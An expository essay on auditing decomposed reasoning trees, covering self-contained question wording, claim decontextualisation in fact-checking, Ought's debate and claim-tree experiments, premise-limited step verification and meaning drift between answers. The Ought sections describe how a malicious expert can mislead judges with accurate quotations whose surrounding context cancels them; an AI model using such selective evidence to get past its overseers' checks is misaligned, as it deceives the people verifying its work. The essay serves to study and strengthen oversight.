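| 4. Units and terms | How many kilometres did the Arden E2 prototype drive on one full charge in the March 2026 laboratory tests at −7 °C? | 5 | 22 |
| 5. Purpose and form | The same, followed by: Purpose: comparison with the required range. Give the lowest result and its temperature, or reply "not tested". | 17 | 39 |

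The child now returns "390 km at −7 °C". Three of the 33 added words were enough to prevent the original error. The rest protect against mistakes that didn't happen, such as reporting a different prototype or an average of several runs. But adding all 33 words lengthened the question from 31 characters to about 230. Two questions of that length would exceed Ought's 400-character limit, even without their answers.

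Some recent systems enforce parts of this procedure. *ClaimDB* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark built on large databases, bans phrases such as "the answer" and "the earlier claim" from its claims, and uses a language model to check that each claim is self-contained. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lets a model expand a name or abbreviation only if the full form appears in the question or the surrounding text, so that it doesn't guess.

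A simple program can catch a leftover pronoun. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes one that splits a sentence about Albert Einstein into two claims, finds that the second begins with "He", and replaces the pronoun with his name. That check would be little help with "What range did the car achieve?", which contains no pronoun.

### Finding the conditions without guessing them

The person writing the question can add "at −7 °C" only if they know about that condition. The parent can discover it, without already suspecting that temperature matters, by first asking a general question about the requirement, such as "What range does the specification require, and under what conditions?" The reply, "500 km at −7 °C", provides the condition to include in the question about the test.

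Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, had a language model follow this order. The model first wrote a list of subquestions, some of which referred to the answers to others. It answered the subquestions that didn't depend on other answers, each in a separate context without the original question or the other subquestions. It then filled those answers into the remaining subquestions and repeated the process until it could answer the original question.

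The researchers tested this on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four sets. The model was right 81.8% of the time, compared with 85.6% when it wrote and answered all its subquestions in one context and 86.0% when it reasoned step by step. Missing context is a likely reason for the gap. While preparing their example prompts, the researchers had to correct subquestions the model had written that nobody could answer in isolation.

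In return, the final answer depended more on the written steps. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the reasoning, the isolated method changed its final answer 33.6% of the time, compared with 9.6% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Misleading hints in the original question, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points instead of 11.3. This helps an auditor, because checking the subanswers is of little use if the parent's answer didn't depend on them. The model dates from 2023, and the effects may differ in size for current models.

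### How often added context changes a verdict

Fact-checking systems provide most of the evidence on how much missing context matters, because many of them split a long text into short claims and check each one separately. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) argue that it is hard to tell whether a claim has enough context just by reading it. In their example, John Smith supports government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a checker might find that he opposes regulation in healthcare and mark the claim false.

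Metropolitansky and Larson count context as missing from a claim only if adding it would change the verdict on the claim. For example, a claim that "the court" helped George W. Bush become president by halting the Florida recount can be judged without naming the court, because only one court fits.

They measured this in three steps:

1. A model wrote the fullest version of each claim that the original text allowed.
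2. The system searched the web separately for evidence on the short and full versions.
3. A model judged whether the evidence supported each version.

They applied this to claims from four extraction methods, using two search systems. Their results add up to different verdicts on the two versions for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, even though all four methods already tried to make claims stand alone. The short version passed and the full one failed for 6.5% to 8.2% of claims, and the reverse happened for 4.4% to 5.9%.

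For another 7.0% to 9.8%, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short one didn't support the full one. "Miller has been described as an architect" could pass on evidence about a Miller who designs buildings, when the original sentence called a political adviser the architect of an immigration policy. An auditor who saw only the verdict would miss this mismatch.

Differences in search results may explain some of the changed verdicts. For 5.3% to 6.5% of claims, the full version failed when checked against its own search results but was supported by the evidence found for the short version. The longer wording evidently led to a worse search in these cases, and the same may have happened with some of the claims whose verdicts differed.

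*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) found a larger effect in biographies written by 12 language models. Rewriting claims so that they could be understood on their own changed 16.25% of judgements from false to true and 3.26% from true to false. Almost half of the changes to true involved replacing a pronoun. For example, "She has appeared in several television series" was judged false until the claim named Susan Sarandon.

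In this study, added context mostly turned failures into passes, while Metropolitansky and Larson saw slightly more passes turn into failures than the reverse. The kind of missing context probably explains much of the difference. If a claim doesn't identify "she", a checker can't match it to any evidence and tends to reject it. A claim that lacks a condition is too broad and can pass on evidence about some other situation, as the claim about the car's 520 km did. Filling in names is therefore not enough, because a missing condition is more likely to let a false conclusion pass.

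These two studies counted changed verdicts without establishing which verdict was right. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, compared a checker's verdicts with human labels on 726 claims about people who share a name with someone else. The checker agreed with the labels on 68.7% of the bare claims and 73.4% to 76.2% of the rewritten ones, depending on the rewriting method. Its accuracy on claims annotators had marked unsupported rose from 22.4% to at most 38.8%, so it still passed most of them.

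A designer can also leave the claim unchanged and give the checker background information. In *ContextClaim* (2026), GPT-4o judged 6,666 claims with and without a short summary retrieved from Wikipedia. The summary substantially raised recall (the share of real positives that the checker finds) but lowered precision (the share of its positive verdicts that are right). The F1 score, which combines the two, rose by just over one point.

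### When a question contains too much

Each added detail could also be wrong or impossible to confirm. In Gunjal and Durrett's example, "the Swedish footballer" is enough to identify Ann Jansson. Adding her date of birth and club makes the claim harder to confirm, because a reliable document about her career may mention neither.

They call a claim with just enough context a molecular fact. Let *M* be the set of rewrites that leave only one reading, and let *E*(*m*) be the set of documents that fully support rewrite *m*. The best rewrite is the one with the most supporting documents:

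*m*\* = argmax<sub>*m* ∈ *M*</sub> |*E*(*m*)|

In the car example, this is a reason to copy only the conditions that the requirement states. If the question also specified "with two passengers and no wind", and the test report didn't record the wind, the child's answer would have to be "not tested". The parent would then not receive the 390 km result, which was enough to settle the matter.

Too much context also makes a failed check harder to interpret. Gunjal and Durrett tested this by taking rewritten claims that contained an extra fact and generating articles that left that fact out. One original claim was that an album came out in 2018, and the rewrite also called it a compilation. An article that gave the release date without mentioning a compilation supported the original claim but not the rewrite. Someone who saw only the failed check might conclude the date was wrong.

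A manual review showed that unnecessary additions had caused misleading failures for 1.7% of claims under a cautious rewriting method and 9.6% under a simpler one. A biography can contain dozens of claims, so even a low rate can produce several such failures.

One remedy is to give the checker the short claim and the context separately, and ask it to judge only the claim. Wanner and colleagues did this with a claim that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera began his wrestling career. The decontextualised version, rewritten to make sense on its own, mistakenly added another wrestler's real name. A checker that read only this version rejected it, but one that received both versions separately correctly accepted the short claim. Across the whole set, supplying context this way changed 16.50% of judgements from false to true and 0.48% from true to false.

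Such a checker can also ignore something it should have judged. A detail that only identifies the car, such as its name, can go in the context, but the temperature has to be in the question because an answer at another temperature is no use to the parent node.

False details can also go unnoticed when the context is part of the claim. In another of Wanner and colleagues' examples, the bare claim that Prince Daniel belongs to the Swedish royal family failed, but a version that called him Prince Carl Philip's sibling passed, although he is Carl Philip's brother-in-law. Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction method, Claimify, makes such additions easier to spot by putting inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

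*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) goes further and stores each condition separately from the core of the claim. It splits "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" into the population figure, a date and an exclusion. A checker can then mark the date as wrong without rejecting the figure. In the car example, the checker could accept "drove 520 km" and reject "at −7 °C".

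Liu and colleagues tested the method on 157 biographies that people had graded fact by fact. With their main model, scoring the parts separately gave an average error of 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.092 when each claim passed or failed as a whole. VeriScore had the highest rates of self-contained claims in their comparison, but they noticed that it sometimes added information that the source didn't contain.

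Splitting doesn't always improve the final verdict. On short claims supplied with their evidence, checking the whole claim at once gave an F1 of 87.6% with one model, compared with 83.5% for TriQua. With a larger model, the scores were 86.2% and 85.9%. TriQua tends to be too strict because rejecting a single part can lead it to reject the whole claim, although Liu and colleagues also traced some errors to flawed or ambiguous labels in the test data. Separate conditions are therefore most useful to an auditor who needs to know why a step failed.

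### Criteria in a grading rubric

Graders who use a rubric often judge its criteria one at a time, so they face the same problem. Some of the criteria at the bottom of a PaperBench tree are nearly self-contained, such as one that requires the code to rescale a reward to between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round down. But another refers to training a model on "the dataset" with the settings in "Section B.1", which only makes sense to someone who has the research paper.

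PaperBench provides most of this context in the judge's packet instead of repeating it in each criterion. Along with the paper, the judge gets clarifications from the paper's authors and sometimes reference notes that the AI system attempting the replication never sees. According to the main text, the judge sees the full rubric, but the appendix lists only the criterion's ancestors and the neighbouring criteria that come before it. The judge is instructed to use these earlier criteria as context without grading them, much as Wanner and colleagues separate a claim from its background.

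The order of the criteria shows that later ones can depend on earlier ones, but it doesn't show which depend on which. Starace and colleagues suggest recording these dependencies explicitly. In an evaluation tree, the question itself can name the earlier answers it depends on, as the rewritten car question does with the required range.

To test the judge, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand and treated their own grades as correct. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early 2025 model, reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. It scored 0.94 on criteria about whether results matched the paper, 0.82 on whether code had run, and 0.72 on whether code was correct. A judge with the whole paper can therefore still be much less accurate on some criteria than on others, even when the questions are clear.

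Larger criteria leave fewer places to lose context. In a preliminary experiment, Starace and colleagues merged everything below a certain depth of the tree into single criteria, which the judge scored between 0 and 1. Grading became about ten times cheaper, and the overall score for one replication stayed close to the original, though other cases went less well. They expect that better judges will not need criteria to be split as finely.

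### A test with an outside reader

Financial auditors already write for readers who weren't involved in the audit. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of public companies in the United States. Its standard *AS 1215* requires an auditor's working papers to contain enough information for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what the auditors did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. The PCAOB's original proposal adapted this test from a US government auditing standard, and the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026 keeps it.

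The same idea gives a practical test for a node's question:

1. Give the question, without the tree, to someone who knows the subject but not the case.
2. Ask them to write down what they would look up and what would count as an answer.
3. Compare their notes with what the writer meant, and add words wherever the two differ.

The writer should stay silent during the test. In a financial audit, too, a spoken explanation can clarify written evidence but is not persuasive on its own. Asking the reader to interpret the question is also better than asking them to rate its clarity. The question about John Smith's support for government regulations, for example, would probably have been rated as clear.

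The choice of reader affects whether missing context gets noticed. The PCAOB assumes a reader who understands auditing and has studied the company's industry. An engineer who works on electric cars would probably ask about the temperature immediately, while a reader without that knowledge might write "look up the range in the test report" and see no problem. Choosing an expert also keeps the question short, because the writer doesn't have to explain why cold weather matters.

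*AS 1215* also requires auditors to keep any significant information they found that contradicts their conclusion. A question can ask for contradicting evidence too. For example, "List any result below 500 km" would have brought back the 390 km result even if nobody had thought to mention the temperature.

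## Judging a step from excerpts and premises

Even when a question is clear, the auditor has to judge the answer using only what is in the packet. Suppose a node's answer is that the Arden E2 drove 390 km at −7 °C, and the node includes a quotation from the test report with that figure. The quotation supports the answer, but the answer no longer follows if the laboratory withdrew the figure two pages later because the battery heater was faulty. An auditor who has only the quotation must decide whether it is enough without knowing what the other pages contain.

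### Two experts and a judge who cannot read the text

Ought studied this problem in 2019 with the game described earlier, in which a judge limited to 650 characters could ask up to six questions before deciding which of two experts was honest and which was malicious. The malicious expert could mislead the judge in almost any way except by lying about a quotation or its position in the review, so the judge could trust only the quotations.

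Ought did not show that judges could reliably pick the honest answer. It had expected good questioning strategies to emerge as people played, but many participants' strategies suited only the rules of the game or questions about music reviews. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text, so Ought planned to give each task to several people and combine their answers. William Saunders and Mati Roy, who both worked with Ought, suggested having the experts first write out their whole arguments in a standard format, then checking those arguments. Ought's next experiment did something similar.

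### The claim-tree experiment

For each trial in the 2020 experiment, Ought picked a random film review by Roger Ebert. An expert read the review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true, or equally confident that it was false. Whether the claim was true or false, the expert then built the best argument for it, using subclaims and quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

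Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, participants saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the claim rested on subclaims, and each subclaim rested on quotations. Participants saw one step without the others and estimated how likely its claim was to be true.

Ought built 51 trees and analysed the 49 in which at least four people had judged every step. The top claim was true in 24 of these and false in 25. The analysis used 2,722 judgements, 1,552 of them on the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees.

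Ought turned these estimates into a verdict by choosing a percentile and a cut-off. For example, if four people put a step at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails with a cut-off of 50%. A tree passed only if all its steps passed.

Ought cared most about not accepting false claims. For each depth, it looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, above 80%:

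| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Cut-off | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

People were guessing at depth 0, where their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when forced to choose, they were right about only 20 of the 51. Accuracy was higher with quotations, but the experiment gives little reason to prefer depth 2 to depth 1. Judges accepted 11 claims at each depth, so the difference in precision reflects only one claim. Some depth-2 judges could also read up to 600 characters, versus 400 at depth 1, although part of the extra text was a fixed template.

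Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, and other settings did worse. At depth 2, the 25th percentile with a 50% cut-off gave a precision of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.59. The median with a 75% cut-off gave an accuracy of 0.55, hardly better than the 0.51 that rejecting every claim would have given.

The results were so sensitive because participants disagreed widely about the same step, and most steps had an average estimate above 50% even when the expert had written the claim to be false. The best depth-2 setting relied on the most sceptical participants, since it used the 1st percentile, which is close to the lowest estimate anyone gave. Less extreme estimates still provided some signal. At the 25th percentile, nine trees with false claims had a step below 25%, compared with one tree with a true claim.

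The claims were also not a fair sample, because Ought's employees wrote them, knew the purpose of the experiment, and were told to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. Many participants judged several steps of the same tree, though Ought excluded judgements from people who reported that this had given them extra context.

### When the rest of the text cancels a quotation

Ought found that many of its false claims had the same structure. Let *S* be the claim, *q* a quotation and *t* the whole review. The quotation makes the claim likely, but the review makes it very unlikely:

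*P*(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but *P*(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

The earlier claim that a film featured high-school activists is the clearest case. The supporting quotations, "rich kids angry at their parents" and "a movie about slumming brats", were accurate, but other parts of the review showed that the claim was wrong. For instance, the review mentioned that one of the activists was a college graduate.

The second expert had 200 characters to correct the impression. A 300-character quotation would have been enough for some claims, but the remarks relevant to others were scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. The remark about the college graduate concerns only one member of the group, so a judge who saw it alone could reasonably think the others were still at school.

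To lower the judge's probability for a claim from 60% to 10%, a rebuttal has to move the odds from 3:2 to 1:9, a factor of 13.5. If the review contains several independent hints and each one halves the odds, the rebuttal needs four of them to bring the claim below 10%. A rebuttal with room for only two leaves the judge at 27%, still above the 23% cut-off that worked best at depth 2.

Demanding stronger support from each quotation would help if nobody chose quotations to mislead. *P*(*S* | *q*) is the average of *P*(*S* | *q*, *t*) over the texts *t* that might surround the quotation *q*. If the average is 0.6, up to 44% of those texts could bring the probability below 0.1. If it is 0.95, at most about 6% could. But an expert who has to defend a false claim will search the review for quotations whose context cancels their support. A judge should therefore trust a quotation the expert chose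 less than the same words found by chance.

Leaving out context can also make a true claim look weak. In one film review, a paragraph describes a character named Ruth who suffers a series of petty humiliations until she snaps. No single sentence reveals much about the film's quality, but the whole paragraph leaves a positive impression. An expert who could use only short quotations would struggle to show that the reviewer liked the film.

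### What caused the wrong verdicts

Ought looked for the causes of the errors at the 25th percentile and a 50% cut-off. This setting produced more errors than the fitted one, with nine false positives (false claims accepted) and 12 false negatives (true claims rejected). Many trees had more than one cause:

| Cause | Trees | Missing context or ambiguity? |
|---|---|---|
| **False positives (9)** | | |
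| Judges overlooked a gap in the evidence | 8 | No |
| A single step was too complex | 8 | No |
| Evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 | Yes |
| The main claim was not clearly false | 3 | Yes |
| The rebuttal was poorly chosen | 2 | No |
| **False negatives (12)** | | |
| Evidence was ambiguous or indirect | 6 | Yes |
| The truth of the main claim was unclear | 5 | Yes |
| A claim was ambiguous or poorly defined | 3 | Yes |
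| The tree didn't give clear enough evidence | 3 | No |
| A subclaim was too specific | 3 | No |

According to Ought's lists of the trees under each cause, ambiguous evidence or an unclear main claim contributed to four of the nine false positives, and all four also had a step that was too complex. In the other five, judges overlooked a gap they could have seen in the material they had, as they did with the claim about a film's political statement spreading around the world.

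Ambiguity and indirect evidence played a larger part in the false negatives, contributing to eight of the 12. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees also contributed to eight, some of them the same cases. The activist example shows how missing context can let a false claim through, but in this experiment the problem more often led judges to reject a true one. The numbers are small, and they depend on Ought's own reading of what went wrong.

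Ought suggested a remedy for nearly every cause. For ambiguous quotations, it proposed letting the second expert reply with a claim instead of another quotation, such as "the reviewer uses 'kids' to mean immature adults". Such a claim can summarise evidence from the whole review in a few words, but checking it would require supporting quotations and a rebuttal, which would make the tree larger. Ought also suggested splitting complex steps, building deeper trees where the evidence was indirect, training judges to deal with figurative language, and having several people review each main claim before anyone built a tree for it. It had not tested any of these remedies and was not confident that they would work.

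### Letting the reader open a quotation

A judge who can open a quotation in the source text has another way to discover that the context cancels it. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a text of around 5,000 words. Some workers had only the text, while others also had up to three quotations for each answer and could click on one to see it in the text. A third version added a short written argument for each answer.

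Workers were most accurate with the quotations and no arguments, and least accurate with the text alone. Some of the quotations were probably misleading, because the writers who chose them earned a bonus whenever a worker picked their answer, even if it was wrong. The quotations still helped overall, but the experiment didn't measure how much of the benefit came from seeing them in context and how much from knowing where to look.

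Adding the arguments didn't clearly help, which casts some doubt on Ought's proposal to use claims as rebuttals. But the arguments in this experiment didn't respond to each other. A rebuttal that explains why a particular quotation is misleading might be more useful.

Software can combine the two ways of reading. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits an AI system's answer into claims and checks each claim first against overlapping 25-sentence excerpts from the source documents. It then checks the claim against the full source, using the most relevant excerpt only as a hint about where to look. It calls one of the errors that the second check should catch "locally entailed, globally overridden", which is the same error as Ought's cancelled quotation.

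On a set of 408 answers, the second check raised the share of faulty answers found from 65.5% to 71.8%, with almost no loss of precision. On a larger set it also found more faulty answers, but it produced enough false alarms that F1 stayed at 0.845. When the same model, GPT-4o mini, read the full source and answer in a single prompt instead of excerpts, its F1 on the smaller set was 0.727, compared with 0.776 for the two-stage method.

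### Showing only the premises that a step uses

There is evidence that a checker can judge a step of mathematical reasoning better when it sees less of the solution. A valid deduction stays valid whatever else is true, so if the packet contains every premise the step needs, the rest of the solution can only distract the checker.

Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had GPT-3.5 number the facts in a question and list, for each step, the facts and earlier steps it used. The model then checked each step separately, given only that step and the items on its list. On valid and flawed reasoning from six sets of problems, these checks were right 69% of the time on average, compared with 57% when the model was given everything before the step. On grade-school mathematics, limiting the context this way raised accuracy from 60% to 84%. When the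 model judged a whole solution at once, it accepted nearly all of them, including 93% of the flawed ones.

The improvement depended on including a worked example in the prompt. Without one, the premise-only check scored just 53%. The check also brought no improvement on a task where the model had to join the last letters of the words in a list. Ling and colleagues suspect this is because each step of that task depends on all the steps before it, so there is nothing to remove.

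Mukherjee and colleagues dropped the requirement that the solver list its own premises. In their method, a model reads the solution up to a given step and picks out the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. It then checks the step's logic against those premises alone. The table shows the percentage of steps that the models classified correctly, first with everything before the step in view and then with only the selected premises:

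| Model and problems | Solutions with a wrong final answer | Solutions with a correct final answer | Overall, including planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, grade-school | 53.8 → 65.2 | 98.3 → 99.8 | 68.5 → 79.8 |
| GPT-4o, competition | 50.9 → 70.1 | 98.6 → 91.8 | 66.5 → 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70b, competition | 55.6 → 70.9 | 96.2 → 77.9 | 69.8 → 75.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8b, competition | 46.9 → 52.2 | 90.6 → 51.0 | 60.2 → 54.9 |

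The models found more errors but usually also rejected more correct steps. This can be worthwhile for an auditor who mainly wants to avoid passing a bad step. For the smallest model, the extra false alarms outweighed the benefit.

Part of the improvement is irrelevant to the auditor's question because it comes from finding accumulation errors. These are valid steps that rest on a false premise, and an auditor should pass them. On grade-school solutions with a wrong answer, GPT-4o identified 13% of accumulation errors with the full context and 45% with selected premises. Its accuracy on steps that were wrong in themselves rose only from 48% to 55%. The larger Llama model improved more on these steps, from 61% to 75%.

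*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, ARES, that removes doubtful premises as well as irrelevant ones. ARES checks the steps in order and uses as premises only claims that have already passed. If a claim seems 80% likely to follow, ARES keeps it in about 80% of its repeated runs and drops it from the rest, then averages the results for each later step.

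On artificial chains of reasoning, where one early mistake spreads through many later steps, ARES reached an F1 of 0.90 with GPT-4o mini, while a judge that read the whole chain scored 0.63. But the later steps often follow correctly from the mistake, so an auditor would pass them. On PRMBench, a set of mathematical solutions, ARES and the whole-chain judge both scored 0.64.

A third set, DeltaBench, helps separate the benefit of checking one step at a time from the benefit of hiding earlier claims. The whole-chain judge scored 0.38, ARES scored 0.71, and checking one step at a time with all earlier claims visible scored 0.70. On these long solutions, nearly all the gain came from checking one step at a time.

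### When the selection is wrong

Leaving out a premise usually does more harm than including an unnecessary one. Ling and colleagues give an example in which 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less fell in April. The model correctly calculated April's rainfall as 0.46 inches, but listed only the second fact as a premise. The check rejected the step because the 0.81 had no source. In an evaluation tree, an auditor could ask for the missing premise instead of failing the node.

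The smallest Llama model probably got worse partly because it was weaker than GPT-4o mini at judging a step once it had the premises. Poor premise selection doesn't fully explain the decline, because the Llama model found 82% of the premises in competition problems, while GPT-4o mini found only 69% and still improved overall, from 63.0% to 69.5%.

Including more premises to be safe is difficult. When Mukherjee and colleagues asked GPT-4o about each earlier step separately, it found 99% of the premises in correct grade-school solutions, up from 94%, but it also marked many steps that were only indirectly relevant. In solutions with planted errors, this method lowered the share of premises found from 95% to 79%. *When the Chain Breaks* describes a 2026 tool that has GPT-5 explain why each selected premise is necessary, so an auditor can at least examine the explanation.

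Even a perfect selection of premises would not have given the judges of the high-school claim the evidence they needed. A premise is something that a step relies on, and the argument that the activists were at school doesn't rely on the remark about a college graduate, so a selector that looked only for premises would leave that remark out. It would also leave out a note that withdraws the car's 390 km figure. When a step depends on evidence that other evidence can cancel, whoever prepares the packet also has to search for material that counts against the answer. That search covers the whole text, so the person or model preparing the packet does the reading that the auditor would otherwise have done.

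A check can also miss a mistake when it has the right premise, because the premise is ambiguous. In another of Ling and colleagues' examples, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and her parents give her more pennies. The question is how many pennies she has now. The model converted the quarters into 250 pennies, treating "pennies" as an amount of money when the question was about coins, and the check didn't catch the mistake.

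### A narrow question with the whole proof in view

More recent systems still ask the narrow question but give the checker more context. In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) have a model rewrite a solution as a series of states, each listing what the solution has established so far. For each step, the checker receives the problem and the full proof but decides only whether the stated reason justifies every change from one state to the next. If a new assumption appears without a reason, the step fails.

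They compared this with a single judgement of the whole proof, using GPT-5.5 for both, on 95 proofs that each contained one planted error. The step-by-step judges caught 29 of 32 hidden premises, while the whole-proof judge caught 20. Both caught 19 of 20 arithmetic errors. This pattern is expected if the method works by exposing unstated assumptions, since a wrong sum is already visible. A missing temperature in the car example is also a hidden premise.

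The advantage did not extend to ordinary answers. On 185 expert-level problems, Theoria approved 105 answers, of which 91.4% matched the answer key. Two whole-answer judges reached 92.4% and 93.3% when they approved the same number. Theoria and the judges tended to make different mistakes, so an auditor could use both methods together. Of the 77 answers that both Theoria and the judge based on Claude Opus approved, 74 were correct. These results fit the view in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) that judging a whole solution remains a strong way to decide whether to accept it, while checking smaller units is more useful for long solutions and for locating errors.

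Checks based on cited premises can also support very long arguments. *Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for research mathematics in which a fresh verifier checks each proposed fact along with the earlier facts its proof cites. In the largest of six case studies, the final theorem depended on 664 verified facts, in chains up to 54 deep. Mathematicians reviewed the resulting papers and found few errors, a much better result than Ought had with trees of about four steps. Steps in Danus are easier to check, though, because nothing elsewhere in the tree can cancel a correct proof.

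Most of the errors that got through concerned how the pieces fitted together or what they meant. In one project, Danus relied on a reference with a faulty definition of "nilpotent", a word mathematicians use inconsistently. The experts noticed the problem, and the system withdrew 23 facts. In the largest project, the completed manuscript solved a version of the problem with rational coefficients when the original question was about integers, an error that could occur even if every fact was sound.

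Danus also introduced errors when turning verified facts into a readable paper, often by compressing several facts into one statement or joining two that didn't quite match. It therefore sends the whole finished manuscript back to the verifier. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a similar final check, in which several reviewers read the original problem and the completed proof as one argument. They look for definitions that change between sections and results used under the wrong assumptions. One concrete, fatal flaw is enough to reject the proof, however many reviewers approve it.

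When a manuscript is too long for one check, Danus splits it into self-contained parts and states the earlier results that each part relies on. The verifier then has to judge each part from those premises.

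## Checking that an answer keeps its meaning from child to parent

An auditor who judges a step from its premises assumes that the premises mean what their authors intended. Meaning drift, a change in how people read a subanswer as it passes from child to parent, makes that assumption false. This happened in the car example, where the laboratory measured 520 km at 23 °C and the parent compared that figure with a requirement for −7 °C. Some answerers shift a meaning on purpose, but drift can also happen without dishonesty.

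### How an honest answer changes

The table gives an invented example of each kind of change.

| Kind of change | What the child found | What the parent takes it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | The car drove 520 km at 23 °C | The car drives 520 km |
| Changed unit | The car has a range of 310 (miles) | The car has a range of 310 (kilometres) |
| Changed reference class | 4% of batteries sent in for repair had a faulty heater | 4% of all batteries have a faulty heater |
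| Lost hedge | Preheating may reduce charging time | Preheating reduces charging time |
| General statement read as universal | Owners charge their cars at home | Every owner charges at home |
| Technical term read in its everyday sense | The new tyres made a significant difference to range (one unlikely to be due to chance) | The new tyres made a large difference |
| "No evidence found" read as evidence of absence | The repair records show no heater failures | The heaters don't fail |

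A wrong unit often produces an implausible figure, but most other changes leave a sentence that reads just as well as before, so technical terms are easy to miss. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) warns that a restricted vocabulary can make a specialist term look like an ordinary one.

How much a parent can conclude from "no evidence found" depends on how much the child searched. If one car in 20 has a heater failure, a child who checks the records of five cars has a 77% chance of finding no failures (0.95<sup>5</sup>), while a child who checks 100 has less than a 1% chance. Both could honestly report "no evidence found", so the parent needs to know how many records the child checked.

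A statement can also lose its force even when all its facts are kept. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who finds that nobody may send a document to a vendor until the security team approves it. The message to the next agent still mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality, and that agent asks to send the document. An auditor who only checked that the message mentioned the approval would find nothing wrong.

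Some changes are harmless because they only weaken the child's answer, so the parent's version still follows from it. For example, "the car drove 390 km at −7 °C" in the child might become "the car drove at least 380 km at −7 °C" in the parent.

### Why both auditors can pass the answer

Let *C* be what the child meant by its answer and *P* what the parent takes it to mean. The parent's conclusion is safe if three things hold:

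1. *C* is true.
2. *P* follows from *C*.
3. The parent's conclusion follows from *P*.

The child's auditor helps to establish the first, and the parent's auditor checks the third. Nobody has the job of checking the second.

Suppose a test finds that new tyres change a car's range by 4 km, a statistically significant difference. The child answers that the tyres made a significant difference to range, and its auditor passes the answer because the statistical test is sound. The parent has to decide whether the tyres are worth an extra €400, and answers "yes, because they make a significant difference". The parent's auditor reads "significant" as "large" and passes that step too.

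A lost hedge is easier to catch at the node where it is first lost, because the packet there contains both the child's "may reduce" and the parent's "reduces". One level higher, the auditor sees only "reduces".

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that standard AI agent designs have the same gap. They have no step in which the receiver of a message checks that it understood what the sender meant, so everyone assumes that communication succeeded until an error appears. The paper does not present measurements of this.

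In the book experiment, too, labelers judged each summary only against the model's inputs. Wu and colleagues say in an appendix that they would ideally have let labelers consult the book when those inputs were contradictory or confusing. They decided against this because their models could read only short texts, and because it would have complicated their software and made the labelers' work harder. Consulting the book would probably have caught some errors, but an answer whose meaning has drifted often isn't confusing, so a labeler might have seen no reason to look.

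### A chain of four levels

Small changes can add up to a false statement even if each one seems reasonable. In this invented chain, a manufacturer wants to know whether to coat the cells in its batteries:

| Level | Answer | Why the change seems acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (bottom) | In 18 of 20 cells tested at 25 °C, the coating slowed ageing | – |
| 3 | The coating slows ageing in most cells at room temperature | 18 of 20 is most, and 25 °C is about room temperature |
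| 2 | The coating slows ageing in normal use | Most cars spend most of the year near room temperature |
| 1 (top) | The coating slows ageing in every country where we sell the car | Customers in all these countries use the car normally |

The top answer is false because batteries in one of these countries often reach 45 °C, a temperature at which the coating breaks down and speeds up ageing. An auditor who compares neighbouring levels sees three modest changes, but one who reads the top answer beside the bottom one can see that a test at 25 °C doesn't support a claim about every country. It is therefore worth comparing some answers with evidence several levels below.

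Rounding can have the same effect. A range of 446 km becomes 450 km to the nearest ten, and 450 km becomes 500 km to the nearest hundred, which would meet the car's requirement. Rounding 446 km directly to the nearest hundred gives 400 km.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) offers a way to calculate how such losses build up. It defines a handoff tax *h* as the extra failure, on a logarithmic scale, when an agent starts from a summary instead of everything the previous agent had. If the length of the text makes no difference to the agent's performance, then

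*h* = ln(*p*<sub>full</sub> / *p*<sub>summary</sub>),

where each *p* is the agent's chance of success. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time with the full material and 80% of the time with a summary pays a tax of about 0.12. The model charges the same tax at every handoff, so three handoffs multiply the chance of success by (8/9)<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.70. Nothing in the definition rules out a negative tax, which would mean that the summary helped. This could happen when the full material is mostly a distraction, as it was in the experiments on checking mathematics from selected premises.

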